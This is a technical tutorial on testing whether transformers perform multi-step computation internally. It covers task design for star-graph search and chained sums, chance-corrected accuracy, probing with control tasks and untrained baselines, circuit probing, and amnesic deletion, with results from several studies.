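Shuffling the premises keeps a network from finding the answer by its position. If the edges are listed branch by branch, the right branch reads `5-9 9-1 1-7`, and the answer is always the same distance before the target. The network can then find the target, 7, and copy the token a fixed number of places earlier, however long the branch is. Xu and colleagues also assign node names at random. If the branches were 1-2-3, 4-5-6 and 7-8-9, the network could get the answer by subtracting 2 from the target.

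Shuffling has a drawback, since Lin and colleagues' network learned a shortcut when trained on shuffled equations. Causal masking may be part of the reason. If `b=a+5` comes before `a=3+4`, no position in the first equation can use the value of a, so the network has to work out b later in the prompt. Training a second network on equations in order shows how much of the difficulty comes from the shuffling.

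The branches should all be the same length, for the reason the star graph shows. The same applies to irrelevant material in other tasks. For example, an unused chain of equations should be as long as the chain that leads to the answer.

Each value should be one token. A model that has to assemble 17 from a 1 and a 7 does work that isn't on the researcher's list of steps, and the value has no single obvious position. As with sorting, the answer should also be one token. Yang and colleagues proved that even a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees if it writes the path from goal to root, one node at a time. Xu and colleagues keep the answer to one token by asking only for the first node on the path from the centre.

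The number of steps should vary independently of the length of the input. Otherwise a network may fail on problems with more steps only because their prompts are longer. In a star graph, 24 edges can form eight branches of three edges, four of six or three of eight. Chance accuracy rises from 1/8 to 1/4 to 1/3 as the branches get longer, so comparisons have to correct for it. In permutation composition every move is a step, but a researcher can pad the sequence with moves that leave the row unchanged. But too much padding makes the task easy. He et al. prove that if almost every input has at most three moves that change the row, a fixed-depth circuit can solve nearly all inputs by picking out those moves and combining them.

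Finally, simple shortcuts should not reveal the right answer. Unbalanced bracket strings should often have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and no employer should be the answer much more often than the others. Chained sums should subtract variables often enough that adding the numbers with their written signs usually gives the wrong answer. Before training, researchers can write each shortcut they can think of as a short program and run it on the test problems to see whether it beats chance, because a network could use any shortcut that does.

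## Training the model and reading its accuracy

Before looking inside a network, a researcher needs one that solves the task and a measure of its accuracy. Research groups have trained similar transformers on graph problems and reported results ranging from chance accuracy on four-step problems to near-perfect accuracy on twenty-step ones. Most of this variation comes from differences in training.

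### Choices to make before training

The network should have at least as many layers as the shallowest known solution. For graph search, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a transformer with $L \ge 3$ layers can look ahead $1+2^{L-3}$ steps, or 3 steps with four layers and 33 with eight, because each extra layer roughly doubles the distance covered. The construction lets every position attend to every other and needs wider vectors for larger graphs, so these numbers don't carry over exactly to a small network with causal masking. Still, if an 8-layer network fails at four steps, too few layers probably isn't the reason. Once the network has enough layers, keeping it small makes it easier to analyze and leaves less room to store answers.

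Training on a single step count is usually a harder test than training on a mixture, because the network has to learn the whole method without easier problems to start from. Either way, the researcher should keep some longer problems out of training to see whether the method works on them.

Test problems should share no partial computation with the training data. For chained sums, Lin and colleagues exclude a test problem if its first two steps appear in training. For permutations of five objects, the rule should apply to the first three moves instead. A network may have to train on most of the 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of moves to learn how moves combine, so holding back pairs could make the task unlearnable. There are 1,728,000 possible three-move openings, so reserving a few thousand for testing leaves almost all of them for training.

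In graph tasks, the prompt contains the edges, so the risk is that a graph repeats. A star with two branches of three edges has seven nodes. If the labels run from 0 to 6, there are only 7! = 5,040 problems, but each can be written in 720 ways by reordering its edges. A filter that compares prompts as text would miss most of the repeats. Sorting the edges before comparing fixes this, and so does drawing the labels from a larger pool. With 100 labels, there are about 80 trillion problems.

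Finally, researchers should repeat each run with several random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) trained 6-layer networks on star graphs with four-edge branches, with 11 runs per setting. In one version, each branch's edges stayed together and in order, so a network could find the answer by its position. Every run succeeded with two branches, but only 4 of 11 did with three branches and 1 of 11 with five. A researcher who trained only one network on the three-branch graphs would probably have concluded that transformers can't learn them.

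### Correcting the score for guessing

On a star graph with $k$ branches, a network that names any neighbour of the centre is right $1/k$ of the time. Xu and colleagues therefore convert accuracy into a score they call skill:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

Perfect accuracy gives a skill of 1, and guessing gives 0. Suppose a network scores 50% on each of three kinds of graph with 24 edges:

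| Graph | Chance | Accuracy | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight branches of three edges | 12.5% | 50% | 0.43 |
| Four branches of six edges | 25% | 50% | 0.33 |
| Three branches of eight edges | 33.3% | 50% | 0.25 |

The network does worse as the branches get longer, but raw accuracy doesn't show this. If the network solves some problems and guesses on the rest, its skill is the share it solves. With eight branches, 50% accuracy would mean that it solves 43% of the problems and guesses right on an eighth of the remaining 57%.

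This interpretation is wrong if the network can rule out some of the answers. On the four-object task, for example, He and colleagues' single-pass networks scored about 1/4 by narrowing 60 possible answers to four. With chance as the baseline, their skill is 0.24, though they may not have fully solved any of the problems. The accuracy of the best known shortcut is a better baseline. Here it is 1/4, so the skill is about zero.

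A small test set can also produce a good score by luck. Xu and colleagues count a score as above chance only if guessing would do as well at most once in 100,000 tests. With 100 test problems and ten branches, guessing gets 10 right on average, and a model needs 26 to count as above chance. With two branches, it needs 72. If the test set has 2,048 problems, a model choosing between two branches needs only about 55%.

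### How many steps models learn on star graphs

Xu and colleagues' smallest network had 8 layers, one attention head per layer and 1.6 million parameters. They trained it separately for each combination of branch length and number of branches (2, 3, 4, 5 or 10) to predict only the first node on the path. They started with three-edge branches and moved on to longer ones if the network beat chance with at least one number of branches.

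The researchers also fine-tuned larger models, meaning they took models that were already trained and trained them further on this task. They couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, so they put three solved examples in its prompt and switched off its written reasoning.

| Model | Training examples | Most steps above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8-layer transformer, from scratch | 100,000 | 3 |
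| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, examples in the prompt | None | 7 |

Larger models handled additional branches much better than longer branches. The small network failed on graphs with ten branches, even with only three edges per branch. Qwen2.5-7B solved those graphs perfectly but, like the small network, failed when branches had four edges. Giving the small network 16 or 32 layers, more heads or wider vectors didn't enable it to solve graphs with four-edge branches, and some of these changes lowered its accuracy on three-edge branches.

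Learning usually happened in two stages. Accuracy on held-out graphs first rose to $1/k$, as the network learned to output any neighbour of the centre. Then accuracy either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed there while the network memorized its training graphs. The small network never finished the first stage on graphs with ten branches, and it finished only the first stage on graphs with fewer branches, each four edges long.

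To find out how the successful networks worked, Xu and colleagues looked at the attention from the last position, which produces the answer. They defined a backtracking ratio, added up over all layers:

$$\text{backtracking ratio} = \frac{\text{attention to edges on the path from target to centre}}{\text{attention to all edges}}.$$

If attention is even, the ratio is $1/k$. In networks that failed, the ratio stayed close to this value. For example, it was 0.20 with five branches of four edges. In networks that solved graphs with three or more branches, it was well above $1/k$. With four or five branches, the earlier layers attended to the target and later layers attended to edges closer and closer to the centre, as if the network were tracing the path backwards.

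With two branches, the ratio was 0.50 even in the successful network, no higher than if attention had been spread evenly. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network followed one branch and chose the other if the first didn't reach the target. The ratio also leaves out any work done at earlier positions, where the network could already be linking edges. And strong attention to an edge doesn't prove that the answer depends on it.

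After training on only five-step graphs, the best fine-tuned models still beat chance at up to eight steps (in one place Xu and colleagues put GPT-4o's limit at nine). On graphs with more steps than those used in training, many of the wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch but further from the centre than the right one. For Qwen2.5-7B, 95% of the errors were of this kind. The models seem to trace back from the target and stop too early. This also explains why skill sometimes fell well below zero, since always stopping early gives worse results than guessing among the centre's neighbours.

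The limits in the table are uncertain. Qwen3-32B solved five-step graphs with four or five branches but was at chance with two, three and ten. GPT-4o solved them with every number of branches except four. A four-branch graph shouldn't be harder than a five-branch one, so these gaps look like the result of unlucky training runs, and training with more seeds might have raised some of the limits.

The strict threshold can also hide above-chance accuracy. Without examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 counts as failing at six steps because it missed the threshold at each of the five numbers of branches separately. Across all five, it got about 207 of 500 problems right, compared with about 138 expected from guessing, a difference far too large to be luck.

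GPT-5.4 is also no longer OpenAI's strongest model. GPT-6 Astra is good at mathematics without writing out its working, so newer models may well get past seven steps on star graphs.

### Discovering a method and executing it

Star graphs became a standard test after Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, reported that transformers failed to learn them. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on 200,000 graphs to write the whole path from the centre to the target. The networks scored 49% to 50% on graphs with two branches of four edges and 19% to 20% on graphs with five branches, which is what guessing gives. Frydenlund got the same result with 2 million graphs.

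At each position during training, the network receives the correct path so far and has to predict the next node. Once it has the first node, it can find every later one by looking up the next edge, without using the target. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. They argue that the network can therefore learn to plan only from predicting the first node.

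Learning the first node alone is hard because there is no partial credit. If a network has ten candidate operations for each of four steps, only one of the 10,000 combinations gives the right node. A network with three steps right scores no better than one with none, so the score doesn't show progress toward the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan note an exception: if the network tends to repeat the same operation at every step, there are only ten candidates. When they trained GPT-2 to predict just the first node, it still scored 50% with two branches and 19% with five.

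These results agree with Xu and colleagues' results for small networks. The shortest branches that Bachmann and Nagarajan tested had four edges, the length at which the 8-layer network began to fail.

The results that seem to conflict come from Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. They trained a 6-layer network without causal masking on graphs that needed between 1 and 20 steps of search, in equal proportions. After 883 million examples, it solved held-out graphs almost perfectly at every number of steps. The even mixture was essential, because ordinary random graphs rarely need more than one or two steps, and a network trained on those did badly on graphs that needed five.

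Xu and colleagues reconcile the findings by separating the ability to discover a method, which requires training to find weights that carry it out, from the ability to execute it, which only requires the network to have those weights. Training on a mixture of depths makes discovery easier because it gives partial credit for tracing three links, while training on four-step problems alone gives none. A network that can trace three links gets every three-step problem right, and then has to repeat the same operation once more to solve four-step problems.

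The best evidence for the distinction between executing a search and discovering it comes from GPT-4o. When Xu and colleagues trained it on six-step graphs, its accuracy on them stayed at chance. When they trained it on five-step graphs instead, it beat chance on both five-step and six-step graphs. So the model could execute a six-step search that it had failed to discover from six-step problems. Written steps helped even more. Models that learned to write out the path backwards solved 20-step graphs after about 20 training updates. Training that gradually removed the written steps enabled the small network to perform six steps on two-branch graphs without writing them out.

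Comparing the studies is less conclusive because Saparov and colleagues used thousands of times more examples than Xu and colleagues gave their small network, as well as different graphs and no causal mask. The mixture may therefore not account for the whole difference. Even with the mixture, a network trained on up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 steps but no more. As the graphs got larger, fewer of the 14 seeds led to a successful network, and larger networks didn't help.

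Training on a mixture of graph sizes isn't strictly necessary either. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend et al., 2026) trained ordinary next-token transformers on star graphs of one size at a time, with up to 50 million different graphs. The networks learned most sizes almost perfectly, including graphs with four-edge branches, when they had to predict the graph description as well as the path. Even 50 million graphs weren't enough when they had to predict only the path. It isn't clear why predicting randomly generated edges helps so much.

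The three-step limit therefore applies to small networks trained in a particular way. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models reached at least five times as many steps on the same task when a training target was added for each intermediate node.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Another way to give partial credit is multi-token prediction, in which the network predicts several upcoming tokens from the same position. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, added extra output layers for this during training but used only the ordinary next-token output in testing. On star graphs with two branches of four edges, predicting one additional token raised accuracy from 50% to 100% with 500,000 training examples. With next-token training, accuracy stayed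 at 50% however much data they used.

The extra token helps because it is one node closer to the end node. If the path is 5, 9, 1, 8, 7, the network has to predict both 9 and 1 when the path so far contains only 5. A network that traces back from 7 only as far as 1 now gets some credit, and it needs just one more link to reach 9. Huang, Zhou and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified two-layer network on two-edge branches. Predicting the extra token trains the first layer to attend to the end node, and the second layer then finds the node before it.

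Multi-token prediction also makes the Clever Hans cheat harder, and that alone could have explained the whole improvement. To test this, Huang, Zhou and colleagues used binary trees, where the path forks at every intermediate node, so looking up the next edge is never enough. On these trees, next-token training improved with more data, which supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation. But multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small network.

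If the training targets include an intermediate result such as node 1, finding node 1 in the network's activations is less surprising, and it doesn't show that the network would have computed it on its own. Training on the final answer alone gives stronger evidence, but fewer networks will learn the task. Training on problems with different numbers of steps is a reasonable compromise, since it makes learning easier without supplying any intermediate results.

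### What accuracy can show

A model can fail because of its training or because it has too few layers, so it helps to check whether adding layers raises the limit. Adding layers raised the limit for He and colleagues' networks on permutations of five objects but not for Xu and colleagues' small network, so that network's limit probably didn't come from having too few layers.

Success is more informative if the task has no known shortcut. In the star graph `8-4 5-9 3-6 1-7 5-2 6-0 9-1 2-8 5-3`, with 5 at the centre and 7 as the target, the answer is 9. Replacing `9-1` and `2-8` with `9-8` and `2-1` changes the answer to 2, but each node still appears equally often and the edges at the centre and the target stay the same. A network that reliably solves both versions must be using the edges in the middle. High accuracy on many held-out graphs of this kind implies that the network does some computation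 over the whole chain.

The network could do that computation by tracing back from the target, following all the branches outward at once, or joining neighbouring edges into longer and longer pieces. It would get the same accuracy with any of these methods.

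## Probing for intermediate results

One way to tell which method a network uses is to look for the values it computes along the way. A probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations, tests for one such value. Suppose a network is solving `a=3+4,b=a+5,b=?`, and one probe can read a=7 after layer 1, while another can read the answer, 12, only after layer 2. The network may be taking two steps in order. But a probe can sometimes do the addition itself, so the network may not have computed the 7 at all.

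### Fitting a probe

Take a two-layer network trained on sums like this one, with the arithmetic modulo 23. The researcher runs it on several thousand new problems and saves the residual stream at all fifteen positions, before layer 1, after layer 1 and after layer 2. That gives 45 vectors per problem, and the true value of a, here 7, is the label for each of them. For each of the 45 places, the researcher then fits a separate classifier:

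$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + u).$$

Here $h$ is the saved vector, and $W$ and $u$ are the weights that the probe learns while the network's own weights stay fixed. The expression in brackets scores each of the 23 possible values, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Finally, the researcher tests the probes on new problems, preferably ones that start with sums the probes haven't seen, and plots accuracy by layer for each position.

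Accuracy at the first four positions should be at chance, about 4%. Causal masking prevents these positions from depending on the 4, and without it, the sum modulo 23 could be any of the 23 possible values. A higher score suggests a mistake in the data.

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure in *Inside the Loop*. Each prompt listed the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, then gave a start node and a number of hops. For example, four hops from node 3 might lead through 11, 6 and 2 to the answer, 9. They fitted a linear probe for every layer and every hop at the position just before the answer, using 4,000 prompts, and tested the probes on 1,000 others. They counted a node as readable when the probe's accuracy was at least 0.5 higher than that of a probe fitted to shuffled labels.

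The nodes became readable at different depths in two kinds of network that solved the task. One was a looped transformer, which ran the same block of four layers eight times. On four-hop problems, the nodes became readable in order, a few layers apart, and the answer was readable by layer 16. In an ordinary 32-layer transformer, no node beyond the start was readable in the first 25 layers. All three intermediate nodes and the answer became readable between layers 26 and 30. These probes covered only one position, so the ordinary network may have done earlier work elsewhere in the prompt.

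### When the probe does the work

A probe with enough capacity can memorize the right answers. If the activations merely identify the pair (3, 4), the probe can learn that this pair goes with 7. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used a control task to measure this. They first fitted probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing the word and memorizing its label. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real parts of speech minus the accuracy on the random ones.

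| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real labels and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorizing. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but dropout, the most common way to limit a probe, did not reliably help.

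For chained sums, a researcher can build the same kind of control by giving each of the 529 possible pairs of numbers a random value from 0 to 22. The test problems must then reuse pairs from the fitting data, because nothing could predict the random value of a new pair. The shuffled labels that Sesodia and colleagues used are a weaker control because memorizing them doesn't help on a new prompt, so they mostly measure chance accuracy.

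*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task is a poor match for the real task, because the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer. The mismatch seems to matter little for parts of speech, where *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that selectivity largely agreed with a rival criterion, the control function, in three languages. The mismatch matters more for arithmetic, because a probe can compute a sum without memorizing anything.

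Even a linear probe can do this. Suppose the activations at the first comma contain separate copies of two numbers, $x$ and $z$, each with its size along its own direction, and the network has not added them. A linear probe can give each possible value $c$ the score

$$2c(x+z) - c^2 = (x+z)^2 - (x+z-c)^2,$$

which is highest at $c = x+z$. For 3 and 4, the score is 48 at $c=6$, 49 at $c=7$ and 48 at $c=8$. With arithmetic modulo 23, this probe is right whenever the two numbers add up to 22 or less, which covers 276 of the 529 pairs, or 52%. So a linear probe that reads a with 50% accuracy, more than ten times chance, would be no evidence that the network had computed it. Random labels wouldn't expose the problem, because this trick doesn't work on them.

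Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, fits the same kind of probe to the network's activations and to plain copies of the inputs. The accuracy on the copies is the "copy ceiling", and only a higher accuracy on the activations suggests that the network has combined the inputs.

Even if a probe can read a sum from the activations, the network may have combined the numbers in some way other than adding them. Shalev Merin probed Qwen2.5-7B one token before it wrote the result of a single-digit sum or difference. The probes read the sum, the difference and four random functions of the two digits with 99% to 100% accuracy. The pair of digits could be identified from the activations, so any function of the pair could be read too. One remedy is to change only the operation. If the network computes the required result, the sum should stand out when the sign is a plus and the difference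 when it is a minus. Accuracy was already at its maximum for both, so Shalev Merin compared how much of the variation in the activations the sum and the difference each explained.

### Untrained networks, correlated answers and failed probes

An untrained network of the same design gives another baseline. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through a layer with random weights, and a linear probe still predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy. ELMo's trained layers gave 97.2% and 96.6%, so most of that accuracy came from the probe being able to identify the word. When Sesodia and colleagues probed an untrained looped network, accuracy stayed within 0.008 of chance, so the signal they found in the trained network came from training.

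Comparing layers by accuracy alone can also mislead. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy, but its second had higher selectivity (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which makes it easier for the probe to memorize.

The intermediate result should also be uncorrelated with the final answer. If the second equation always added 5, *a* would always be 5 less than the answer, and a probe for *a* would succeed wherever the network represented the answer. Drawing the last number at random from 0 to 22 fixes this, because every answer modulo 23 is then equally likely for every value of *a*.

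A probe that finds 7 at the final position may still be reading 12 minus 5, since the network may hold both numbers there. Shalev Merin encountered this ambiguity with Ouro-1.4B, a looped language model, on problems of the form a+b-c. A probe could read a+b just before the last digit of the answer, but it could equally have been reading the answer with c added back. Probing at the first comma avoids the ambiguity, because causal masking keeps both the 5 and the answer from reaching that position.

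Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the probe to control for several correlated quantities at once. They predict the activations from a set of known features, then remove one feature and measure how much worse the prediction gets. For the chained sum, the features would be the three numbers, the answer and the value of *a*. If the prediction gets no worse without *a*, then *a* explains nothing beyond what the other features already explain.

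A low probe score is weak evidence that a value is absent. Shalev Merin probed four language models at the last token of word problems for a digit that appeared in the question. An ordinary probe read the digit with 12% to 27% accuracy, where chance is 10%. When Shalev Merin compared ten versions of each question that differed only in that digit, average accuracies rose to around 80% or higher. The digit was present, but differences between questions had obscured it. This is less of a concern for small networks trained on one fixed format, where Shalev Merin found no such gap. Still, one of Sesodia and colleagues' looped networks solved eight-hop problems even though hops 2 to 7 never became readable.

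### GPT-2 and the k-th smallest number

Hou and colleagues used a probe to look for every step of a solution inside a language model. For each k from 1 to 8, they fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 to find the kth smallest number in a list. They used about 980,000 lists of 16 numbers, with one token per number. Accuracy on new lists was 99.4% for k=2 and 91.3% for k=8. They hypothesized that GPT-2 finds the k smallest numbers and then takes the largest of them.

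Hou and colleagues probed GPT-2's attention weights instead of its residual stream. GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and every head at the last position gives each listed number a weight. They averaged the heads in each layer to get 12 weights per number. To keep the probe from learning the task itself, they used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no weights to train and labels a new case by the most similar stored cases.

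The probe had two jobs: to decide which numbers were candidates, and to decide which candidate was the answer. Hou and colleagues measured both with macro F1, which scores each class on its misses and false alarms and then averages the classes. With k=2, a probe that never calls anything a candidate is right for 14 of the 16 numbers, or 87.5%, but its macro F1 is only 47%. They then corrected for what the same probe could read from a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same formula as for skill, with the random network's F1 in place of chance:

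$$S = \frac{F_1 - F_1^{\text{random}}}{1 - F_1^{\text{random}}}.$$

For the candidates with k=2, this gives (0.9677 − 0.4860) / (1 − 0.4860) = 0.94.

| What the probe had to find | F1, fine-tuned GPT-2 | F1, random weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates, k=2 | 96.8% | 48.6% | 0.94 |
| Answer among the candidates, k=2 | 99.5% | 73.2% | 0.98 |
| Candidates, k=8 | 89.3% | 49.7% | 0.79 |
| Answer among the candidates, k=8 | 97.0% | 50.5% | 0.94 |

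The correction matters because the probe scored 73.2% at telling the smaller number from the larger even with random attention weights, while guessing between two candidates gives about 50%. Random weights probably helped because they still treat different tokens differently, and the larger a number is, the more likely it is to be the second-smallest.

To see at which layer each kind of information appeared, Hou and colleagues gave the probe only the attention weights up to a given layer. The candidate score was already high in the first few layers, but the answer score didn't become high until layer 10. They conclude that the lower layers find the k smallest numbers and the upper layers choose among them.

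Next, they tested whether the network's accuracy depended on the heads behind this pattern. For each head, they averaged the attention weights over the test lists, once by the rank of the number and once by its position in the list. They then computed the entropy of each average, which is low when the head concentrates on a few ranks or positions. Removing the 10% of heads with the lowest entropy by rank, about 14 of the 144, reduced accuracy substantially, while removing the 40% with the lowest entropy by position made little difference.

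Hou and colleagues also probed LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on true-or-false questions that required combining a few given statements. With four solved examples in the prompt, the probe's score for finding the useful statements fell from 0.45 with four statements to 0.09 with 24. Its score for placing the useful statements in order fell only from 0.93 to 0.80, and LLaMA still answered 86% of the 24-statement questions correctly. Across random samples of questions, accuracy correlated more closely with the ordering score (0.71) than with the finding score (0.27). On school science questions, the probe found the useful statements almost perfectly, but LLaMA's accuracy was only about 56%.

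### Did GPT-2 take two steps?

The hypothesis has only one intermediate stage, and that stage is hard to separate from the answer. Once the network has found the k-th smallest number, the candidates are the numbers up to it. In chained sums, drawing the last number at random makes the intermediate result independent of the answer, but no choice of lists can do that here.

High attention to the k smallest numbers also doesn't show that the network has selected them. A single head could have an attention weight that halves each time a number goes up by 1. On the list 7, 2, 9, 4, it would give 78% of its attention to the 2, 19% to the 4, 2.4% to the 7 and 0.6% to the 9. A probe that counts every weight above 1% as a candidate would correctly find the three smallest numbers, even though the head only favours small numbers and its weights don't depend on k. The same cutoff would fail on many other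 lists, so this alone may not explain a score of 0.94, but it shows that a high candidate score can come from a head that selects nothing. GPT-2 without fine-tuning solved none of the problems and still had a candidate score of 0.22 for k=8.

Hou and colleagues found a similar pattern with lists of 64 numbers. As k rose to 32, accuracy fell to about 15%. The answer score dropped to zero at around k=20, but the candidate score stayed above 0.30. They take this as a sign that GPT-2 works in sequence and that the second step fails first. However, a network that had a general preference for small numbers and no longer found the answer would produce the same scores.

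The pruning test shows that heads sensitive to rank matter. But any method of finding the k-th smallest number has to use the numbers' sizes, so the test doesn't show that some heads find candidates and others choose among them. To test that, a researcher would have to remove the early heads and the late heads separately and check whether each removal causes the kind of error the hypothesis predicts.

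The results are evidence against the simplest alternative, method B, in which one head spreads its attention evenly and an MLP block counts. A network that used only this method would score about zero on both measures and wouldn't depend on heads that concentrate on a few ranks.

The late attention to the answer is stronger evidence against any method that uses only one attention layer. The second-smallest number is 4 in the list `2 4 7 9` and 7 in the list `8 4 7 9`. In the first attention layer, a head's score for a number depends only on that number, its position and the token at the last position. None of these changes between the two lists for the 4 or the 7, so if the head attends more to the 4 than to the 7 in one list, it also does so in the other. A head that reliably attends most to the second-smallest number must therefore be using the results of an earlier layer.

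Averaging over heads weakens this argument. The 2 might draw away some of one head's attention and the 8 some of another's, so the average could shift from 4 to 7 although neither head changed its preference. Hou and colleagues would have to show the pattern in single heads. Even if single heads attend to the answer in layer 10, an earlier layer may already have found it by counting, and the late heads may only look up the matching number. A probe that could read the answer from the residual stream well before layer 10 would support this explanation.

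Gatmiry and colleagues have more direct evidence for the upper limit that their sorting networks seemed to pass between layers. The second layer's attention scores depended strongly on which number the current position had attended to in the first layer, and hardly at all on what the listed numbers' positions had attended to. This shows what the first layer passes on and where the second layer uses it, which averaged attention weights can't show.

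Barez and colleagues give a more general reason for caution, which is that attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance.

### Circuit probing

*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) introduces a probing method meant to identify the part of the network that computes a value. The method searches within one attention or MLP block for a small set of neurons whose combined output depends on that value, instead of training a classifier on the activations.

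The search trains a mask that keeps some neurons and switches off the rest, while the network's weights stay fixed. It favours masks that make the block's outputs similar when two inputs share the value and different when they don't, and it penalizes keeping many neurons. Lepori and colleagues then store one output for each possible value and check whether each new output is closest to the one stored for the correct value. Finally, they remove the chosen neurons from the full network and measure how much its performance drops.

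"Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing" first examines a one-layer transformer trained to compute a²−b² modulo 113. Since a²−b² = (a+b)(a−b), the network could square the numbers and subtract, or multiply their sum by their difference. Circuit probing found a² and −b² in the attention block but not a+b or a−b. Linear and nonlinear probes gave the same result.

The methods disagreed on a network trained to compute a²+b modulo 113, which never needs b². Linear and nonlinear probes both read b² with 100% accuracy, because anything that identifies b also determines its square. Circuit probing scored 54.9%, close to its chance level of 50%. (Chance is this high because only b and 113−b have the same square, so about half the test inputs contain the same b as the stored example.)

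Ordinary probes could also decode a² almost from the start of training. The circuit-probing score rose gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000, while the network's accuracy on new problems became nearly perfect only at about epoch 17,500. Circuit probing therefore seems to have tracked the computation as it developed, whereas the ordinary probes mostly detected the input.

In another experiment, a network learned two tasks. Both used a modulo 29, but one also used b modulo 31 and the other c modulo 23. Lepori and colleagues removed the neurons that circuit probing had linked to each value:

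| Neurons removed | Accuracy on the task with b | Accuracy on the task with c |
|---|---|---|
| For a (found on the task with b) | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| For b | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| For c | 48% | 4.8% |

Removing the neurons chosen for *a* ruined both tasks, as expected if both tasks use them. Removing those chosen for *b* or *c* did more damage to the task that needs that variable. But 28% and 48% are still poor results for tasks that should have been unaffected, so the chosen neurons probably contribute to other computations too. Removal also proves little when the search for neurons has failed. In the *a*²+*b* network, removing the neurons chosen for *b*² destroyed performance, although circuit probing had found no sign that they computed it.

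Lepori and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-2 Small and linked subject-verb agreement to neurons in the attention block of layer 6. Removing these neurons made the model worse at choosing between "is" and "are", while removing the same number of random neurons did not. They found no such neurons for subject-verb agreement in the larger GPT-2 Medium.

Searching for a mask is a form of training, so it needs the same controls as any other probe, including a test on an untrained network. Lepori and colleagues also warn that a failed search doesn't prove that a network lacks a computation. Every value the method found in the arithmetic networks, such as a² or b modulo 31, depends on only one input number. The method has not yet found a value like the 7 in `a=3+4,b=a+5,b=?`, which a network can get only by combining two input numbers.

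## Checking whether a readable result is used

Suppose a probe reads a=7 at the first comma of `a=3+4,b=a+5,b=?` and passes every control. The network could still be getting 12 by adding 3, 4 and 5 at the question mark, without using the 7. Deleting the 7 from the activations and checking whether the answer changes is an imperfect test. The answer can stay the same even if the network uses the 7, and it can change because the deletion damaged something unrelated.

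### Why networks hold values they don't use

A probe can detect information that a network doesn't need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained recurrent networks, an older design that processes one token after another, to say whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They then inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings, where it was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still identify the strings that contained a c with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information.

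A probe may also pick up something that only correlates with the value. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a linear probe can give weight to correlated features even when the value's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

The network may also store the value twice. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, describe a vector containing two identical copies, where the probe learns to read one and the later layers use the other. They found a lot of duplication in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. The first half of each BERT vector carried about 2.2 units of information about a word's place in the sentence structure, the second half carried 2.6, and the whole vector carried only 2.7.

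### Deleting what the probe reads

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, delete everything that a linear probe can read and then measure how well the model does its task. If the probe uses a single direction $w$, the new activation is

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\,w.$$

Removing the component along $w$ sets the probe's reading to zero and leaves everything at right angles to $w$ unchanged. A probe for $a$ has one direction for each of the 23 possible values, and the method deletes them all. A new probe may still recover $a$ from what is left, so Elazar and colleagues fit another, delete its directions too, and repeat until a linear probe does no better than always guessing the most common value.

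In a 64-dimensional residual stream, three rounds of deletion could leave nothing. The control is therefore to delete the same number of random directions. If that hurts performance as much, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the value.

Elazar and colleagues tried this on BERT's last layer, which has 768 dimensions. BERT could see the words it had to predict, so it got 94% of them right before any deletion.

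| Property deleted | Probe accuracy before | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
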